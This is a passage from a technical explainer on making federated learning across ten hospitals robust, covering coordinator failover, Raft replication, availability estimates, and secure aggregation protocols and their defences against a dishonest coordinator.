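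A standby server cannot tell whether the main server has crashed or is merely unreachable. If only the link between them breaks, the standby takes over while the old server carries on, and the hospitals receive two different models. Google's system avoided this with a shared locking service, which records the one program, called the Coordinator, that owns each population of phones. When a Coordinator failed, the machines that accept connections from phones detected this and started a replacement, and the lock ensured that they started exactly one. When a less central machine failed, training lost only the phones connected to it.

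In Meta's system, described in *Papaya*, phones that are already training keep going when the coordinator crashes, and only new assignments stop. The machines elect a new coordinator, which typically spends 30 seconds rebuilding the list of assignments from the other machines' reports. Each assignment has a sequence number, so the new coordinator can spot machines that are still working from an old list and tell them to stop.

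Participants can also keep training while they wait for the server. *SuperSFL* (2026) does this for split learning, in which the server holds part of the network and participants normally cannot train without it. It gives each participant a small output layer so that training continues during an outage, then merges the work when the server returns. Hospitals that use federated averaging already hold the whole model, so they could keep training without an extra layer. But their models drift further apart the longer they train alone, so the contract should cap the number of local steps.

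### A replicated coordinator

A locking service can also crash, so Google's Chubby, a well-known one, is itself a group of servers that make decisions by majority. The same method can protect the coordinator directly. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, a widely taught version of this method. Each server keeps a log, an ordered list of decisions, and Raft ensures that all the logs end up the same. One server at a time is the leader, and the others follow it.

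Elections work like this:

1. The leader regularly sends each follower a short signal, or heartbeat.
2. A follower that hears nothing for a while starts a new numbered term, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each server waits a random time before doing this, so two seldom start at once.
3. A server votes only once per term, and only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as its own.
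4. A candidate with votes from a majority of all the servers becomes leader. If nobody wins, a new term begins.

The leader records a decision by adding it to its own log and sending it to the followers, along with the position and term of the previous entry. If a follower lacks that previous entry, it rejects the new one. The leader then goes back through the log until it finds where the two logs agree, and replaces everything after that point in the follower's log with its own entries. Once a majority has stored the entry, it counts as committed and the leader can act on it.

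Raft is safe because any two majorities overlap. If six of ten servers stored the record that round 41 is complete, then any six that elect a new leader must include at least two that have it, and those two will not vote for a candidate without it. Requiring a majority also solves the standby's problem, since an old leader that has lost contact with the rest cannot reach a majority and so cannot commit anything.

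If all ten hospitals run a replica, a majority is six, so the system tolerates four crashes. It also tolerates four with nine replicas, where a majority is five. The tenth replica adds no protection, and it allows a five-five split in which neither half can proceed. Ongaro and Ousterhout give five servers, which tolerate two failures, as a typical number.

The leader can store the model file on several machines and log only its fingerprint, the round number, the budget spent and the list of hospitals whose updates counted. These entries take up a few kilobytes per round.

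Raft assumes that servers fail only by stopping. A server that breaks the protocol could vote twice in one term. Tolerating this requires larger quorums, a topic that belongs with committees and ledgers.

*DIST-FL* (2026) describes a replicated design that spreads the merging of updates over several servers with trusted execution environments. In a test with nine servers, crashes of ordinary servers left the accuracy curve almost unchanged, and a crash of the leader caused a short delay. Training stopped when more servers crashed than the design tolerates.

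### How much availability replicas buy

Suppose each server is up 99% of the time and failures are independent. A single server is then down for about 88 hours a year. With three replicas, the coordinator works if all three are up or exactly two are:

$$0.99^3 + 3 \times 0.99^2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.9997$$

That is 99.97% availability, or about 2.6 hours of downtime a year. A server with one standby has a higher calculated availability, 99.99%, because only one of the two machines has to be working. But that figure assumes the standby takes over exactly when it should, and two machines cannot decide this by majority vote.

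The calculation fails when something can take down all the replicas together. If the three servers share a cloud region that is unavailable 0.1% of the time, the total falls to 0.999 × 0.9997, or 99.87%. Extra replicas in the same region barely help:

| Arrangement | Available | Downtime per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| One server | 99% | 88 hours |
| Two of three, independent | 99.97% | 2.6 hours |
| Three of five, independent | 99.999% | 5 minutes |
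| Two of three, sharing a region | 99.87% | 11 hours |
| Three of five, sharing a region | 99.90% | 9 hours |

Docker, whose software runs groups of servers with a similar majority rule, advises spreading them over at least three availability zones, which are separate sites within a cloud region. With only two sites, one must hold the majority, and losing that site stops the whole group. Three zones still share a region and a provider. Some designs instead keep the copies close together. *Totoro+*, for example, copies the coordinator's state to the two machines physically closest to it, which makes recovery fast but leaves all three copies exposed to the same power cut.

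Shared software is a worse problem than shared location, because hosting replicas in different places does not protect them from a bug they all have. Replicas process the same log in the same order, so an entry that crashes the leader will also crash its successor. Three replicas running an old version of FLARE would all have had the flaws that NVIDIA disclosed in April 2026.

Replicas that share an administrator can still fail together. One person with access to all of them can delete them with one mistaken command, and one unpaid bill can close the account they all run on. For the ten hospitals, three replicas run by three different hospitals' IT departments would probably be more independent than five run by the company, even if each hospital's server were less reliable.

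### A coordinator role that rotates

Members can also take turns as coordinator. In September 2026, Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues tested this in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator*. Five participants, one of whom could be malicious, trained a model to detect indoor fires in camera images. The coordinator used an aggregation rule that keeps running sums of each participant's updates and expels anyone whose updates keep pointing in the wrong direction.

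At the end of each round, the coordinator hands its successor the model, the running sums, the list of members in good standing and their attendance record. A participant is eligible if nobody has flagged it, it took part in at least 80% of the last five rounds, and it responded in all of the last three. Eligible members take the role in a fixed order. Argyrou and colleagues compared this with a fixed coordinator, averaging over three runs:

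| Attack | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, rotating | Round of expulsion, fixed | Round of expulsion, rotating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 95.75% | 95.65% | – | – |
| Reversed update | 95.53% | 95.75% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Update shrunk by half | 95.50% | 95.78% | 16.7 | 16.0 |
| Small reversed update | 95.45% | 95.45% | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Rotation made no real difference to accuracy, measured as the average of the accuracy on fire images and on the rest. Without an attack, each participant led 20 of the 100 rounds. Argyrou and colleagues also ran the system on six cloud machines, one for the coordinator and five for the participants. The run shows that the handover works between separate machines, but the machines were not independent, because all six were in one private cloud network.

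A malicious member takes its turn as coordinator until the others expel it. This happened once in the test with small reversed updates, and accuracy did not suffer. In a group of five, an attacker who lasts 16 rounds would coordinate about three of those rounds. But all five attacks in the study change only the update that a participant sends. A malicious coordinator could do much more, such as editing the model or removing honest members from the list it hands over. Argyrou and colleagues warn that an attacker cannot become coordinator when the server is fixed, and that safety-critical deployments should keep the risk in mind.

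Rotation also gives limited protection against crashes, because each round still has only one coordinator. If it crashes before the handover, the state is lost unless others have a copy. The study reports no test of such a crash. Handovers can also be large. With a 43 MiB model, two running sums for each of ten hospitals come to 860 MiB per round. After ten rounds, every hospital would have seen individual updates from all the others, which previously only the company had seen.

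In Swarm Learning, the best-known medical system of this type, an elected member merges everyone's parameters at each synchronisation. Members join through a private blockchain, a shared record that only approved members can write to. The models diagnosed leukaemia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung conditions from more than 16,400 blood samples and 95,000 chest X-rays, and they generally beat models trained at a single site. *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* (Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes the design as having no central coordinator. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* more exactly describes it as having a central server that the members elect and that changes during training.

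The *Nature* experiments provide little evidence about failures, because all the simulated sites, up to 32, ran on two servers. The commercial version had a single point of failure. When HPE, the company behind the software, released version 2.0.0, it acknowledged that training used to stop for good if the first network node, called the sentinel, went down (HPE, 2023). The new version connects all the network nodes to one another, lets any of them take over the sentinel's work, and picks a new leader if the current one fails during a merge. If the old leader comes back, it rejoins as an ordinary member.

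Researchers still use the system. *SwarmMAP* used three peers, each representing an institution, to train models that label cell types. One of the five components of HPE's framework manages licences, so a federation that adopts it should check what happens to training when that component is unreachable.

### Regional coordinators

Large federations can place a coordinator in each region and one above them, because a weighted average can be computed in stages. Each regional coordinator multiplies each hospital's update by its record count, adds the results, and passes on the sum and the total count. The top coordinator adds the regional sums and divides by the overall count, which gives the same result as averaging all the hospitals' updates at once. If the ten hospitals form regions of four, three and three, and the largest region's coordinator fails, six hospitals and 6,000 records remain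 for that round.

The top coordinator still needs one of the protections above. A fault-tolerant tree also takes significant effort to build, according to *Adaptive Aggregation For Federated Learning* (2022), because every machine has to watch its parent and its children for missed signals. Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani (2026), in *Distributed Federated Learning by Alternating Periods of Training*, drop the top level. Each server trains with its own participants for a while, and then the servers combine their models. They prove that, with suitable settings, all the servers end up close to the same ideal model, and illustrate this with simulations.

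*ERIS* (2026) divides the model's parameters among the aggregators, each of which merges one slice for all participants. If an aggregator fails, its slice stays unchanged for that round and catches up later. Accuracy stayed close to normal until about half of the links between participants and aggregators failed. Beyond that, training could not finish within the 200-round limit.

The most detailed measurements of training across sites come from outside federated learning. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that trains language models on several groups of chips, called learners. Each learner trains independently, and a central program, the syncer, merges their parameters piece by piece without waiting for every learner.

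Douillard and colleagues simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so one failed roughly every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that drops broken chips and continues. The resulting models scored about the same, 69.8 against 69.7 on text and 58.6 against 59.4 on images.

How long the syncer waits turned out to matter a great deal. On hardware of mixed speeds, the team compared three rules:

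| Rule for merging | Time spent on useful work | Text score | Image score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Merge as soon as one reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one, then a short grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

A hospital coordinator makes the same choice when it sets a deadline. A sensible starting point is to wait for the minimum number of hospitals that the federation already needs for privacy, then allow a short grace period.

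Two of the recovery methods would also suit hospitals. A learner that returns after a long absence copies the model from a healthy peer, so the syncer does not have to stop for it. The syncer also records which learners it included in each merge, so engineers can replay a run exactly. The hospitals need such a record anyway, to check that the coordinator includes all of them.

The syncer is still a single component. It runs on ordinary processors, which Douillard and colleagues consider highly stable, and the simulated failures affected the training chips. If the syncer fails, the system falls back on checkpoints. Files saved by separate machines at different moments may be inconsistent, so the syncer adds a marker to its messages when it saves. Each learner saves its own state when the marker arrives, and the syncer also stores any messages that were still in transit.

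### Replicas can still read and alter updates

All of these designs protect against a coordinator that stops. If the coordinator can read updates, however, replicating it gives an intruder more places to steal them from. With three replicas, training stops only if at least two fail, but the updates can leak through any one of them. If an intruder has an independent 1% chance per year of getting into each replica, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

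Replication also does not stop a dishonest leader from altering the model. Under Raft, the followers store what the leader sends them, so they would commit a model even if it contained a backdoor. They could catch a false average by recomputing it, but each follower would need to see every hospital's update.

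## Hiding each participant's update from the coordinator

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum of the participants' updates but no single update. Federated averaging needs only the sum. An intruder who breaks into the coordinator, or any replica of it, finds each update only in scrambled form. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the protocol that most later ones build on or depart from.

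Secure aggregation also works when hospitals have different record counts. Each hospital multiplies its update by its record count and submits the count as an extra number. The coordinator then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the sum of the counts.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose participants 1, 2 and 3 have updates of 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the coordinator does not know. The lower-numbered participant adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it. Participants 1 and 2 agree on 20, participants 1 and 3 on −4, and participants 2 and 3 on 11.

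| Participant | Update | Mask with 1 | Mask with 2 | Mask with 3 | Number sent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | – | +20 | −4 | 21 |
| 2 | 7 | −20 | – | +11 | −2 |
| 3 | 9 | +4 | −11 | – | 2 |

Each mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the numbers sent add up to 21, the same as 5 + 7 + 9.

Masks drawn from a limited range would still reveal something about an update. If no mask were larger than 20, two masks could add at most 40, and the coordinator could infer from a message of 45 that the update was at least 5. The protocol avoids this by making all numbers wrap around at a fixed size, as hours do on a clock. With a size of 100, the participants send 21, 98 and 2, and the total of 121 wraps around to 21. If each mask is equally likely to be any number in the full range, so is each message, whatever the update.

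Updates must be whole numbers, so participants round them first. The range must be large enough to hold the largest possible sum. If ten hospitals round each parameter to 16 bits, the sum needs 20 bits, which makes each upload a quarter larger.

A real mask is as long as the model, and exchanging millions of random numbers with every other participant would be slow. Each pair therefore agrees on a short seed, and both expand it into the same mask with a pseudorandom generator. Diffie-Hellman key agreement lets them do this through the coordinator without revealing the seed to it. One hospital picks a secret $a$ and publishes $g^a$, and the other picks $b$ and publishes $g^b$. Both can compute $g^{ab}$, but the coordinator, which sees only the two published values, cannot feasibly do so.

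Each round needs fresh masks. If participant 1 used the same masks in two rounds and sent 21 and then 24, the coordinator would know that the participant's update had risen by 3.

### Repairing the sum when someone drops out

If participant 3 goes offline before sending anything, the masked updates from participants 1 and 2 add up to 21 − 2 = 19, but their actual updates add up to 12. The extra 7 comes from −4 and 11, the masks that participant 3 would have cancelled. The coordinator could ask participants 1 and 2 for those masks, but one of them might drop out before answering, which would leave more masks to recover.

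Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that any $t$ pieces rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing. For a threshold of two, the secret is the value of a straight line at $x = 0$. To share the number 8, a participant picks a random slope, say 3, and hands out points on the line $8 + 3x$, which are 11, 14 and 17 at $x$ = 1, 2 and 3. Any two points determine the line and therefore the 8, while a single point is consistent with any secret. A threshold of $t$ uses a polynomial of degree $t-1$ instead of a line.

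Before sending its update, each participant splits the private key used to compute its masks and gives every other participant one piece. When participant 3 drops out, $t$ participants send the coordinator their pieces of participant 3's key. The coordinator rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks −4 and 11, and subtracts them from 19 to get 12.

This repair can expose a participant's private update. If participant 3 was only slow, its message of 2 arrives after the coordinator has recovered the masks, and the coordinator can compute the update as 2 − 4 + 11 = 9. A dishonest coordinator could also learn an update by lying about who dropped out.

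Each participant therefore adds another mask of its own and splits that mask's seed into pieces too. If participant 3's own mask is 30, it sends 32 instead of 2. The coordinator collects pieces of the key for participants who dropped out and pieces of the own-mask seed for those who stayed. Honest participants never release both kinds for the same participant. If the coordinator falsely reports participant 3 as missing, it can remove the shared masks from participant 3's message, but the result is 39, which still includes the mask of 30 that hides the update.

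The version that withstands a malicious coordinator has five steps:

1. Participants sign their public keys and send them to the coordinator, which passes them on.
2. Participants split their secrets, encrypt each piece for its recipient and send the pieces through the coordinator.
3. Participants send their masked updates.
4. The coordinator lists everyone whose update arrived, and participants sign the list.
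5. Participants check one another's signatures and send the pieces that the coordinator needs.

Against an honest-but-curious coordinator, the signatures and the fourth step are unnecessary.

If the coordinator crashes during the fifth step, its replacement may have a different list of survivors. Hospitals that have already released pieces must not release more under the new list, so the simplest failover rule is to abandon the round and start again with fresh keys.

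### Choosing the threshold for ten hospitals

The coordinator might tell some hospitals that hospital 3 dropped out and tell the rest that it stayed, in order to collect both kinds of pieces. The fourth step prevents this if the threshold is high enough. An honest hospital signs only one list, while a hospital that colludes with the coordinator can sign two. With $n$ hospitals and $c$ colluders, two conflicting lists can get at most $(n-c) + 2c = n + c$ signatures between them, and each list needs $t$. The protocol is therefore safe if

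$$2t > n + c$$

For ten hospitals, the rule gives these options:

| Threshold | Absences tolerated | Colluding hospitals tolerated | Fewest honest updates in a sum | Rounds that fail if each hospital misses 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.006% |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 9 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 8.6% |

The last column assumes that hospitals miss rounds independently. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest a threshold just above half (six here) if only the coordinator may be dishonest, and just above two thirds (seven) if it may have accomplices. Eight is probably better for hospitals, since the extra protection would cause only about one round in a hundred to fail.

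Colluders can always subtract their own updates from the sum. If the threshold is eight and five of the ten hospitals collude, the coordinator could leave out two honest hospitals and learn the sum of the other three's updates. With more colluders than the table allows, the coordinator may be able to isolate one hospital's update. If the number of colluders reaches the threshold, they can rebuild everyone's keys. Nine colluding hospitals can work out the tenth's update from the released average without any attack.

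A hostile hospital can also stop a round by sending malformed messages, and Bonawitz and colleagues left identifying the sender to future work. The coordinator cannot detect a harmful update that it cannot read, so later protocols have participants prove properties of their updates without revealing them.

### What the masks cost

Each participant exchanges keys and pieces of secrets with every other, so the overhead grows with the size of the group but shrinks relative to the update as the model gets larger. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with 1,024 participants and a model of about a million 16-bit numbers, each participant would send 1.73 times as much data as without protection. With 16,384 participants, the factor rises to 3.62 for the same model but is 1.98 for a model of about 17 million numbers.

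Dropouts mostly cost the coordinator time. In tests with 1,000 participants and 100,000 numbers each, a participant needed 1.7 seconds of computing. The server needed much longer when people dropped out:

| Participants who dropped out | Server time |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 4.9 seconds |
| 10% | 181 seconds |
| 30% | 414 seconds |

The server has to recompute one mask for every pair of a missing and a remaining participant. With 100 missing and 900 remaining, it recomputes 90,000 masks at about two milliseconds each. With ten hospitals and three missing, it would need only 21, plus the seven remaining hospitals' own masks. For a model of 11 million parameters, the 2017 prototype would take about six seconds, so computing time is no reason for the hospitals to avoid secure aggregation.

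In 2020, *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* reduced the server's total communication by having each participant share masks with only a small random set of neighbours. The total now grows only slightly faster than the number of participants, instead of with its square. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google used this version to train keyboard models of roughly 1,000 to 3 million parameters.

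Recovery also takes more communication than necessary. Designs with information-theoretic security, which holds regardless of an attacker's computing power, typically size the recovery messages for the worst possible dropouts. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a scheme that adapts to the dropouts that actually occur and proves it optimal in nearly all cases, though the result is only theoretical so far.

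### Sending a single message

Protocols with several steps work poorly on phones. In an example from *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), ten phones check in per second, so gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and some of the first may have left by then. Newer protocols let each phone send one message and leave, and a small committee helps the server recover the total.

*Willow*, presented at CRYPTO 2025, uses encryption in which both messages and keys can be added. Suppose the three participants encrypt 5, 7 and 9 by adding secret keys of 30, 41 and 12. They send 35, 48 and 21, which add up to 104. Anyone who knows that the keys total 83 can calculate the sum of the messages, 104 − 83 = 21, without knowing any single key. The real scheme also adds random noise that makes the keys unrecoverable, and rounds the noise away at the end.

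Participants also encrypt their keys with the committee's public key and attach them to the same message. The server adds up the encrypted keys and asks the committee to decrypt only the total. If a participant never sends its message, no recovery step is needed. Keys are short, so the committee's work does not grow with the size of the model. Bell-Clark and colleagues tested a committee of 100 members, more than half of whom must be honest.

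A fake participant could add the encrypted keys of participants 1 and 2, reverse the sign and submit the result as its own key. The total would then be 30 + 41 + 12 − 71 = 12, which is participant 3's key and unlocks the 9. Willow therefore makes each participant prove that it knows the key it encrypted, without revealing that key. Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WillowFold*, found a gap in the original security proof. It did not require the participants' proofs to resist forgery by an attacker who has seen many genuine ones.

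A malicious server could also send the committee a single participant's encrypted key instead of the total. To prevent this, Willow has verifiers check that the total combines keys from the stated number of participants, each counted once. A verifier working alone reads up to 1.5 KB per participant, or about 12 GB for 8 million participants. WillowFold replaces this data with one proof of under 60 KB, which takes less than a second to check for 8 million participants.

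A Willow participant uploads 53 KB for 1,000 numbers, 494 KB for 100,000 and 38 MB for 10 million. The same numbers sent unprotected at 16 bits each would take 2 KB, 200 KB and 20 MB, so the relative overhead is large only for small models. A phone takes up to 1.8 seconds to make the proof. The server takes about 0.4 seconds per participant to check it, over a hundred times as long as the earlier committee protocol Flamingo needed. Bell-Clark and colleagues accept this because the server can check proofs in parallel, and they estimate the cost for a million participants at under 50 US cents.

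*OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) also uses one message per participant and a committee, and the server's computation stays below a second as the number of participants grows. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) drops the masks. Each participant splits its update into pieces for a committee, whose members add the pieces they hold and return the totals. With 100,000 participants on 5G, each with an update of 100,000 numbers, *DisAgg* was 4.6 times as fast as *OPA*. But it assumes an honest-but-curious server, and because the server picks the committee, a malicious one could pick accomplices.

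In May 2026, Google announced its own single-message protocol. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes how each phone sends one encrypted message, while committees of phones hold hints for unlocking a total with added noise. Servers run the protocol inside trusted execution environments as a second layer of protection. The description closely matches Willow, which Gascón and Raykova helped design.

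Google is using the system to collect statistics, not to train models. The statistics measure how well Android's SafetyCore, which supports on-device warnings about unwanted content, performs across phones. Gascón and Raykova give no committee size or dropout limit, so outsiders cannot tell how many colluding phones would break the protection.

The ten hospitals would gain little from a single-message protocol, since their servers can easily stay online through five steps. If they still want one, the open-source framework Flower offers a single-message module contributed by JPMorgan. They would need to check how the protocol they choose handles dropouts. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) tests its protocol only without dropouts, and that protocol multiplies the data sent by about 12.

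### Splitting updates between servers, or sharing a key

Two servers can do the same job without masks or a committee, provided their operators do not collude. Each participant splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server:

| Participant | Update | Part for server A | Part for server B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 48 | −43 |
| 2 | 7 | −12 | 19 |
| 3 | 9 | 31 | −22 |
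| Sum | 21 | 67 | −46 |

Each server publishes its sum, and the difference, 67 − 46 = 21, is the total of the participants' updates. Participants can drop out as long as both servers leave out the same ones. If only server B leaves out participant 3, the result is 67 − 24 = 43, which is meaningless.

Using two servers also creates two points of failure. If each is up 99% of the time, both are up only 98% of the time. The hospitals could instead use secret sharing with three servers, any two of which can rebuild the sum. That brings availability back to the 99.97% of a three-way replica, but any two operators could collude to read every update.

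Bell-Clark and colleagues point out that both operators must be able to handle everyone's data, which makes a second operator hard to find for millions of phones. Ten hospitals would send a few hundred megabytes per round, so a university could run the second server. The university should not use the company's cloud provider, because the provider's staff might then be able to reach both halves.

The hospitals can instead use homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. They encrypt their updates, the coordinator adds them without decrypting, and the hospitals decrypt the total. In the simplest version, every hospital holds the same decryption key, so any hospital that gives the key to the company exposes everyone's updates. A threshold version splits the key so that, say, eight hospitals must cooperate to decrypt.

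The threshold version has two drawbacks, according to Bell-Clark and colleagues. Encrypted updates are larger, and each key holder's communication grows with the size of the model. The key holders must also check what they decrypt, or a malicious coordinator could submit one hospital's update as the total. Willow reduces the extra communication by using threshold encryption only for the short keys.

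For the ten hospitals, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Who could break the privacy | When a round fails |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, threshold of eight | The company with six or more hospitals | Three or more hospitals are absent |
| Two servers | The two operators together | Either server stops |
| Three servers, any two sufficient | Any two operators | Two servers stop |
| Encryption, one shared key | The company with any one hospital | The coordinator stops |
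| Encryption, eight of ten needed to decrypt | The company with eight hospitals, or fewer if the others decrypt without checking | Fewer than eight hospitals help to decrypt |

A crashed coordinator also stops the masking protocol and threshold encryption, so both still need the failover arrangements described earlier.

### Different models for different hospitals

Secure aggregation hides individual updates within their sum, but it cannot ensure that the sum contains more than one real update. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a malicious server can exploit this by sending the real model to a victim and a crafted one to everyone else. The crafted model's weights keep a layer's neurons at zero for every input, so that layer's gradients are zero too.

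If participant 3 is the victim, the others submit updates of 0, and the sum is participant 3's update, 9. The attack needs one round and works with any number of participants, even if the secure aggregation is perfect. The other participants could notice that their updates are all zeros, but the victim sees nothing unusual.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a version that is much harder to spot. The server suppresses just two parameters in the other participants' models, about 0.0007% of the network they tested. In the victim's model, it trains those two parameters to react only to one chosen image. If the summed update is not zero at those positions, the victim probably has that image in its training batch. On three datasets of small images, this inference was correct about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128, and over 96% in the worst case. A company could use this to find out whether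 a hospital holds a specific patient's scan.

The fingerprint comparison described earlier stops both versions if the hospitals sign their fingerprints and compare them before they submit anything. Pasquini and colleagues also propose computing each mask from both the pair's seed and the model received, which needs no extra step. Two participants still get the same mask if they received the same model, but otherwise their masks are unrelated and do not cancel.

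In the example, participants 1 and 2 still use the masks 20, −4 and 11, and with updates of 0 they send 16 and −9. Participant 3 has a different model, so its masks are, say, 17 with participant 1 and −6 with participant 2. Its update is 9, so it sends 9 − 17 + 6 = −2. The coordinator's sum is 16 − 9 − 2 = 5, and it cannot recover the 9 without knowing the mismatched masks.

This fix does not suit federations that deliberately combine updates from different model versions so that slow participants can still contribute. Pasquini and colleagues call model inconsistency an open problem in that setting. Willow has no pairwise masks, but its proofs can include an identifier, and a designer could put the model's fingerprint in that identifier for the verifiers to compare.

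Neither defence helps if every hospital receives the same crafted model. When each hospital takes a single training step, the sum of ten gradients is equivalent to the gradient of one large batch. Diana and colleagues' attack could separate that gradient into individual records. Secure aggregation would hide which hospital a record came from, but not the record itself, so the hospitals still need to inspect the model before training it.

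### Invented participants

Participants receive one another's public keys through the coordinator, which could replace them with its own. Hospital 3 would then think it shared masks with nine other hospitals, but it would share them all with the company. The company would know every mask and receive every piece of hospital 3's own-mask seed. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore assume an independent register of keys, in which each participant can register a key only for itself. Google's keyboard did not have this protection in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues state that its guarantee depended on an honest-but-curious server and a correct key exchange.

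Ten hospitals can solve this easily. Their security staff can exchange key fingerprints when the hospitals sign the contract, and each hospital's software can reject any key that doesn't match one of those fingerprints. When a hospital replaces its key, it should confirm the new one with the others by phone, not through the company.

Phones need a public directory that anyone can audit. Willow needs one only for the committee and the verifiers, which is a much smaller job, but its server can still invent ordinary participants. It could combine one real phone's update with thousands of fake ones that are all zeros, and the verifiers would count thousands of participants and approve the total. Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest adding noise to limit how much the total reveals about the real phone.

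### Groups that are too small

When a sum covers only two participants, each can work out the other's update from it. Participants must therefore enforce the minimum group size themselves, because a malicious coordinator would lower it. In DisAgg, however, the server sets the thresholds, and in Google's keyboard system the company's own code review enforced the minimum. The hospitals should build the threshold of eight into their software and make it reject any other value.

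Large groups can also leak a hospital's update when they overlap, as in the earlier example of a round repeated without the tenth hospital after a crash. A hospital should therefore contribute only once to any given version of the model.

That rule also blocks an attack that Pasquini and colleagues describe, in which the server combines the sums from many rounds to separate the participants' contributions. The attack works only if the server keeps sending the same model, participants train on the same data each time, and the server knows who took part in each round. These conditions are rare on phones. Hospitals that train on all their scans in every round, under a coordinator that records who took part, meet the last two.

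### What the sum gives away

Even a correctly computed sum of ten hospitals' updates contains information about their data. Bonawitz and colleagues note that a server might learn from a sum of phone updates that someone in the group typed a certain word, without learning who. Hospitals are easier to tell apart than phones. If one hospital has most of the scans of a rare disease, anything the sum reveals about that disease probably came from that hospital.

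Noise limits what anyone can infer from the sum. Hospitals that do not trust the coordinator to add it can add it to their own updates before masking, and secure aggregation reduces how much each must add. Suppose the noise in the sum needs a standard deviation of $s$. The variances of independent noise add, so each of ten hospitals needs to add noise with a standard deviation of only $s/\sqrt{10}$, or about $0.32s$. Without secure aggregation, each hospital would need the full $s$ to hide its own update, and the noise in the sum would have a standard deviation of about $3.2s$.

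Colluders can leave out their noise, and absent hospitals add none. With a threshold of eight and five colluders, the sum may contain only three honest updates, so each hospital should add noise with standard deviation $s/\sqrt{3}$, or $0.58s$. If all ten take part honestly, the noise in the sum has standard deviation $1.8s$, which is more than $s$ because each hospital adds enough noise to avoid having to trust the others.

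Noise does not make the model inconsistency attack harmless. Pasquini and colleagues point out that if the server isolates one participant, any information that gets through the noise is about that participant. The hospitals therefore need both defences.

### Testing with a dishonest coordinator

A designer can test most of these protections with a coordinator that breaks the rules on purpose, running on made-up patient data. The routine checks come first. The hospitals submit known numbers, some of them disconnect at each of the five steps, and the result must equal the sum of the updates that arrived. Then the coordinator starts to cheat:

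| What the test coordinator does | What the hospitals' software should do |
|---|---|
| Sends one hospital a model with a single changed parameter | Stop the round, or produce a sum that is pure noise |
| Sends nine hospitals a model that yields zero gradients | Refuse to submit an update of all zeros |
| Replaces one hospital's public key, or adds an eleventh member | Reject the unknown key |
| Lowers the threshold to two | Refuse to start |
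| Lists seven survivors when the threshold is eight | Refuse to release any pieces |
| Asks for both kinds of pieces for one hospital | Release one kind at most |
| Requests a second sum for the same model without hospital 3 | Refuse to contribute |

To test the noise statistically, the designer trains the model many times, adds an invented patient to one hospital's data in half of the runs, and has an attacker guess from the sums which runs included the patient. Differential privacy limits the attacker's success. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a negligible $\delta$, an attacker who wrongly reports the patient in 5% of the runs without it can correctly report it in at most about 14% of the runs with it (2.7 times 5%). If the attacker reaches 40% over enough runs to rule out luck, the noise is too small or some hospital is not adding it. A result below 14% is less conclusive, because a better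 attacker might still exceed the limit.

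## Checking that the coordinator did what it promised

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the company, but it doesn't let the hospitals check the total that the company announces. They rely on the company's promises to compute the sum correctly, run the agreed program, and add the agreed noise. The hospitals can check the sum mathematically, but checking which program ran and whether it drew its noise honestly usually takes special hardware, because the program runs on someone else's machine.

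### Checking a sum without seeing its parts

A commitment is a published value that fixes a number without revealing it. The simplest kind uses powers. For example, participants with updates of 5, 7 and 9 publish 2⁵, 2⁷ and 2⁹, which are 32, 128 and 512. Multiplying these powers adds their exponents, so the product is 2²¹, or 2,097,152. Anyone can check a reported total of 21 by confirming that 2²¹ equals the product. A reported total of 22 would fail the check because 2²² is twice the product.

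With ordinary numbers, it is easy to see that 32 is 2⁵. Real schemes use arithmetic that wraps around at a very large number, where nobody knows a practical way to recover a large exponent from its power. This is the discrete logarithm problem. In *PRoVeFL* (2026), the servers that combine encrypted updates compare such powers for every parameter. An honest server that finds a mismatch withholds its share of the decryption, so the wrong result is never decrypted.

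Plain powers still hide small numbers badly. A parameter rounded to 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, so an attacker can compute the power for each one and look up the match. A Pedersen commitment prevents this by multiplying in a second base with a random exponent $r$:

$$c = g^{u}\,h^{r}$$

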